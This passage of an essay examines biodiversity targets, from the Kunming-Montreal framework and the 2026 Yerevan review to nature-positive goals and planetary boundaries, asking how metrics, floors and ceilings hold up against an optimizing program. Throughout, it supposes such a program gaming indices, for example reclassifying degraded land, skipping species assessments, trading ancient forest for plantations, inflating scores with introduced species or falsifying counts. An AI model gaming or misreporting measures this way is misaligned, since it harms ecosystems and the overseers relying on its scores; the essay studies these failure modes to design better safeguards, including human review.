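A program could meet some of the fixed shares with little ecological improvement. Target 2 requires 30% of degraded areas to be under effective restoration by 2030, so a project counts long before the ecosystem recovers. The area required also depends on what is classified as degraded. A country with 1,000 square kilometres of degraded land must have 300 under restoration, but only 240 if it reclassifies 200 of the 1,000 as healthy. Target 3, the 30% conservation target, also sets conditions for the quality and governance of the conserved areas. As with the Aichi target, a program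 would optimize only the percentage unless its designers scored each condition separately.

A proportional cut needs a baseline, and the framework gives none for extinction. It cites an estimate that species are disappearing at least tens to hundreds of times faster than their average rate over the past 10 million years. If the true figure is 100 times, a tenfold cut would leave extinctions at ten times that average. The commitment to halt extinctions also covers only species known to be threatened, so a program would score better by not assessing little-known species.

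Meeting a target can leave most of the problem in place. Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity* reports an estimate of about $2.4 trillion a year in subsidies that can harm nature. A $500 billion cut would leave almost four-fifths of that.

Mongabay's *Nations adopt Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022) records complaints about vague language and watered-down targets. Vague language makes it hard to hold a government to its promise, and it would force a program's designer to choose a number or leave the quantity unbounded. The phrase about healthy and resilient levels still makes ecological sense, because it implies that a population can be large enough, which an abundance index does not.

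### Progress, and the conference in Yerevan

The agreement doesn't combine its 23 targets into one score, but a 2026 draft review of progress gives each target an overall score from 0 to 1. Half of the score reflects countries' assessments of their own progress, adjusted for how much of the global target their national targets cover, and the other half comes from agreed indicators. The draft drew on national reports from 129 countries and other members of the treaty. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), which covers the draft, concludes that governments will miss the 2030 targets unless they speed up rapidly.

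Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar (2026) point out in *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030* that only one target scored well enough for the green category. Target 8, on climate change, scored 0.75, the lowest score that counts as green. Yet countries rated only 43% of their related national targets as achieved or on track, and only 18% of countries supplied any numerical data for Target 8, the smallest share among the first ten targets. For Target 4, on threatened species, 68% supplied data and the indicator score was zero. If countries tend to leave out bad results, a target can look healthier because they measure it less.

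Even the simplest figure, the share of land and sea that existing national commitments would protect by 2030, is uncertain. UN secretary-general António Guterres put it at 26% of land and 12% of the sea, according to Common Dreams' *As Biodiversity Summit Begins*. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* gives roughly 23% for land and water together. Guterres's two figures average about 16% when weighted by area, so the 23% probably covers a different set of waters.

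Dunne and colleagues report that countries raised $186.4 billion over four years, less than the target for a single year. Only five countries submitted estimates of pesticide concentrations in the environment. Most targets are so far from completion that their caps would hardly restrain an optimizer today. A program told to protect 30% of the sea would still gain from every square kilometre it added, and it would have four years to find the cheapest ones.

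Governments discussed the review at the Convention's seventeenth conference, COP17, held in Yerevan from 19 to 31 October 2026. They adopted the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities up to 2030 that includes cutting harmful subsidies and raising more money. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports that governments didn't agree on how countries should speed up their work. Funders announced nearly $2 billion, according to allAfrica's *Nations Chart 'Yerevan Pathway' to Speed Up Action for Nature*. That is about 1% of the yearly finance target.

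Geo News' *Nations commit to get nature goals back on track* (2026) quotes the French minister Monique Barbut, who called the outcome "not commensurate" with the crisis. A WWF spokesman considered it a step forward, despite weaknesses on subsidies. Some delegations accused others of obstructing the approval of scientific reports. These disputes matter for any target because governments that negotiate over the evidence can influence their own scores.

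Governments will next meet in Ecuador in 2028. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global review of collective progress* schedules the second review for the following conference, which would fall in 2030 if the meetings stay two years apart. The review would then come too late to correct a program that had met the targets in a harmful way.

### Nature positive as a net goal

The framework's mission of halting and reversing biodiversity loss by 2030 closely matches a goal that campaigners call nature positive. In *Nature Positive*, Locke, Rockström and colleagues (2026) define the goal as a net improvement in ecological conditions between 2020 and 2030, on the way to full recovery by 2050. Nature as a whole must be in better condition than in 2020, but not every species, ecosystem or natural process has to improve.

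Counting losses against gains makes the goal achievable, since some losses by 2030 are probably unavoidable, but it also allows gains in one ecosystem to offset losses in another. In a hypothetical region, each ecosystem has a score that combines its area and condition, and two plans each raise the total by 5%.

| Ecosystem | 2020 | Plan A, 2030 | Plan B, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient forest | 50 | 20 | 50 |
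| Wetland | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Young woodland | 20 | 55 | 22 |
| **Total** | **100** | **105** | **105** |

The plans count equally toward a net target, and a program would choose Plan A if selling the old timber paid for the planting. A separate floor for each ecosystem, set at its 2020 score, would allow only Plan B.

Locke and colleagues would reject Plan A too. Their first priority is to prevent the loss of intact ecosystems, because people can't restore them in the time available, and they require people to secure the remaining intact nature by 2030. Their proposal is therefore a net goal with a constraint. A company or program that adopted only the net goal would lose the protection for intact ecosystems.

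Martine Maron and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that nature positive must not undermine the mitigation hierarchy, which requires developers to first avoid damage, then reduce it, then repair it, and compensate elsewhere only for what remains. *Research offers nature positive path to end and reverse biodiversity loss* (Cannon, 2026) quotes a different criticism from the ecologist Nathalie Pettorelli, who asks whose perspective counts and who bears the costs. A total can rise while one village loses its forest and another gains a park, and floors for ecosystems would not reveal this either unless they applied locally.

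Better measurement would help expose such swaps. In a commentary published alongside *Nature Positive*, Marco Lambertini of the Nature Positive Initiative calls for universal, practical metrics that allow others to hold governments and companies to account. Separate figures for his organisation's four components of the state of nature would show more than a single total. But metrics can't determine whether a gain in one place should be allowed to offset a loss in another.

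Floors can also miss a loss at a larger scale. Locke and colleagues warn that a large wild region could meet its targets for species and individual ecosystems while the whole biome collapsed. The Amazon rainforest generates much of its own rain, and estimates suggest it can do so only while 75–80% of the forest is intact. People have already cleared about 17%. A program could keep 500 breeding harpy eagles, the minimum Locke and colleagues use for a viable population, while clearing so much forest elsewhere that the rains failed and the eagles lost their forest too.

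They therefore propose floors for natural processes too, such as 80% of tropical forest cover and, in partly developed landscapes, 80% of natural river flow. These would close an important gap, but a cost-minimizing program would still permit losses down to the floor. With 83% of the Amazon standing, it would permit the loss of another three percentage points. Locke and colleagues would ideally restore cover to 90%, and they note that some researchers refuse to name any acceptable loss.

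Too many floors can make a plan impossible. No ecosystem can grow if none may shrink, so farmland could never become marsh again. Floors on area work better if they apply only to natural ecosystems. Their effect also depends on how ecosystems are categorized. A single floor for "forest" would allow Plan A, because the young woodland would make up for the lost area of ancient forest.

### The boundary for biosphere integrity

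Scientists have also tried to set a minimum for the whole planet. The planetary boundaries framework identifies nine processes that keep the Earth in a state similar to that of the past 12,000 years, and proposes a limit for each. In 2015, Will Steffen and colleagues suggested keeping the BII at 90% or more as a provisional limit for how well the living world functions. They were very unsure where the danger began, and gave an uncertainty range from 90% down to 30%.

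Katherine Richardson and colleagues replaced this limit in 2023. They objected that the BII's relationship to the functioning of the Earth system was poorly understood, and that estimates of the index relied partly on expert judgement with unknown errors. Their new measure is the share of plant growth that people appropriate, either by harvesting it or by changing the land so that less grows. They set the limit at 10% of preindustrial plant growth and estimated that people now appropriate about 30%.

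With this change, an optimizer can't raise the score by releasing beetles, and plant growth has a clearer connection with the carbon cycle and the food available to animals. But the measure ignores which plants are growing. If a program replaced a native forest with an equally productive thicket of alien shrubs and left it unharvested, the measure would show almost no appropriation.

Richardson's group sets a separate limit for the variety of life, fewer than 10 extinctions per million species each year. For a group of 10,000 species, roughly the number of birds, that allows about one extinction a decade. Each limit must be met separately, so low use of plant growth can't make up for a high extinction rate. Both limits can still be met with the alien thicket in place if enough of the native species survive elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues designed the limits to diagnose risk to the planet,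 and limits suited to that purpose can be far too loose for a single forest.

### Testing the designs

We can compare these designs using the site from the BII discussion, which originally had two native species with 50 individuals each. In a severe version, the program cuts each native species to 5 individuals and adds 1,000 newcomers. In a milder version, it leaves 40 of each.

| Design | Natives at 5 and 5, plus 1,000 newcomers | Natives at 40 and 40, plus 1,000 newcomers |
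|---|---|---|
| Site BII, capped at 1 | Full score | Full score |
| MSA, target of 0.8 | Fails, at 0.10 | Passes, at 0.80 |
| Floor of 40 for each native | Fails | Passes |
| The same floors, and at most 100 newcomers | Fails | Fails |
| Separate goal, with no native allowed to decline | Fails | Fails |
| Human review | Depends on what the reviewer sees | Depends on what the reviewer sees |

The BII gives both versions the maximum score because a cap can't fix an index that rewards the wrong thing. MSA does much better, but because it is an average, it would also pass a site with 50 individuals of one native species and 30 of the other. A separate minimum for each native species would reject that site, but limiting the newly arrived species also requires a maximum.

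In the design with a separate goal, such as growing a fixed amount of food, the measures of nature only restrict how the program pursues that goal. The program gains nothing by adding newcomers. This removes most of the incentive to exploit an index, although the program would still gain from falsifying a count that restricted it. But it also has no reason to repair existing damage. If the natives had already fallen to 5 before the program started, it could leave them there forever. A designer who wants recovery has to add a modest restoration target, with its own floors and ceiling.

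Reviewers who see the species list, and not only a score of 1, will probably ask what happened to the native species instead of approving the replacement. They have to review the plan before anyone releases the new animals, because removing 1,000 established animals may be impossible. Nobody can review a million plans this way, so the floors and ceilings would have to rule out most of them first.

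People are most useful where a fixed rule gives the wrong answer. If the climate warmed and 200 butterflies of a southern species reached the site on their own, the program would have to remove half of them to meet the ceiling of 100 newcomers, but a warden could let them stay.
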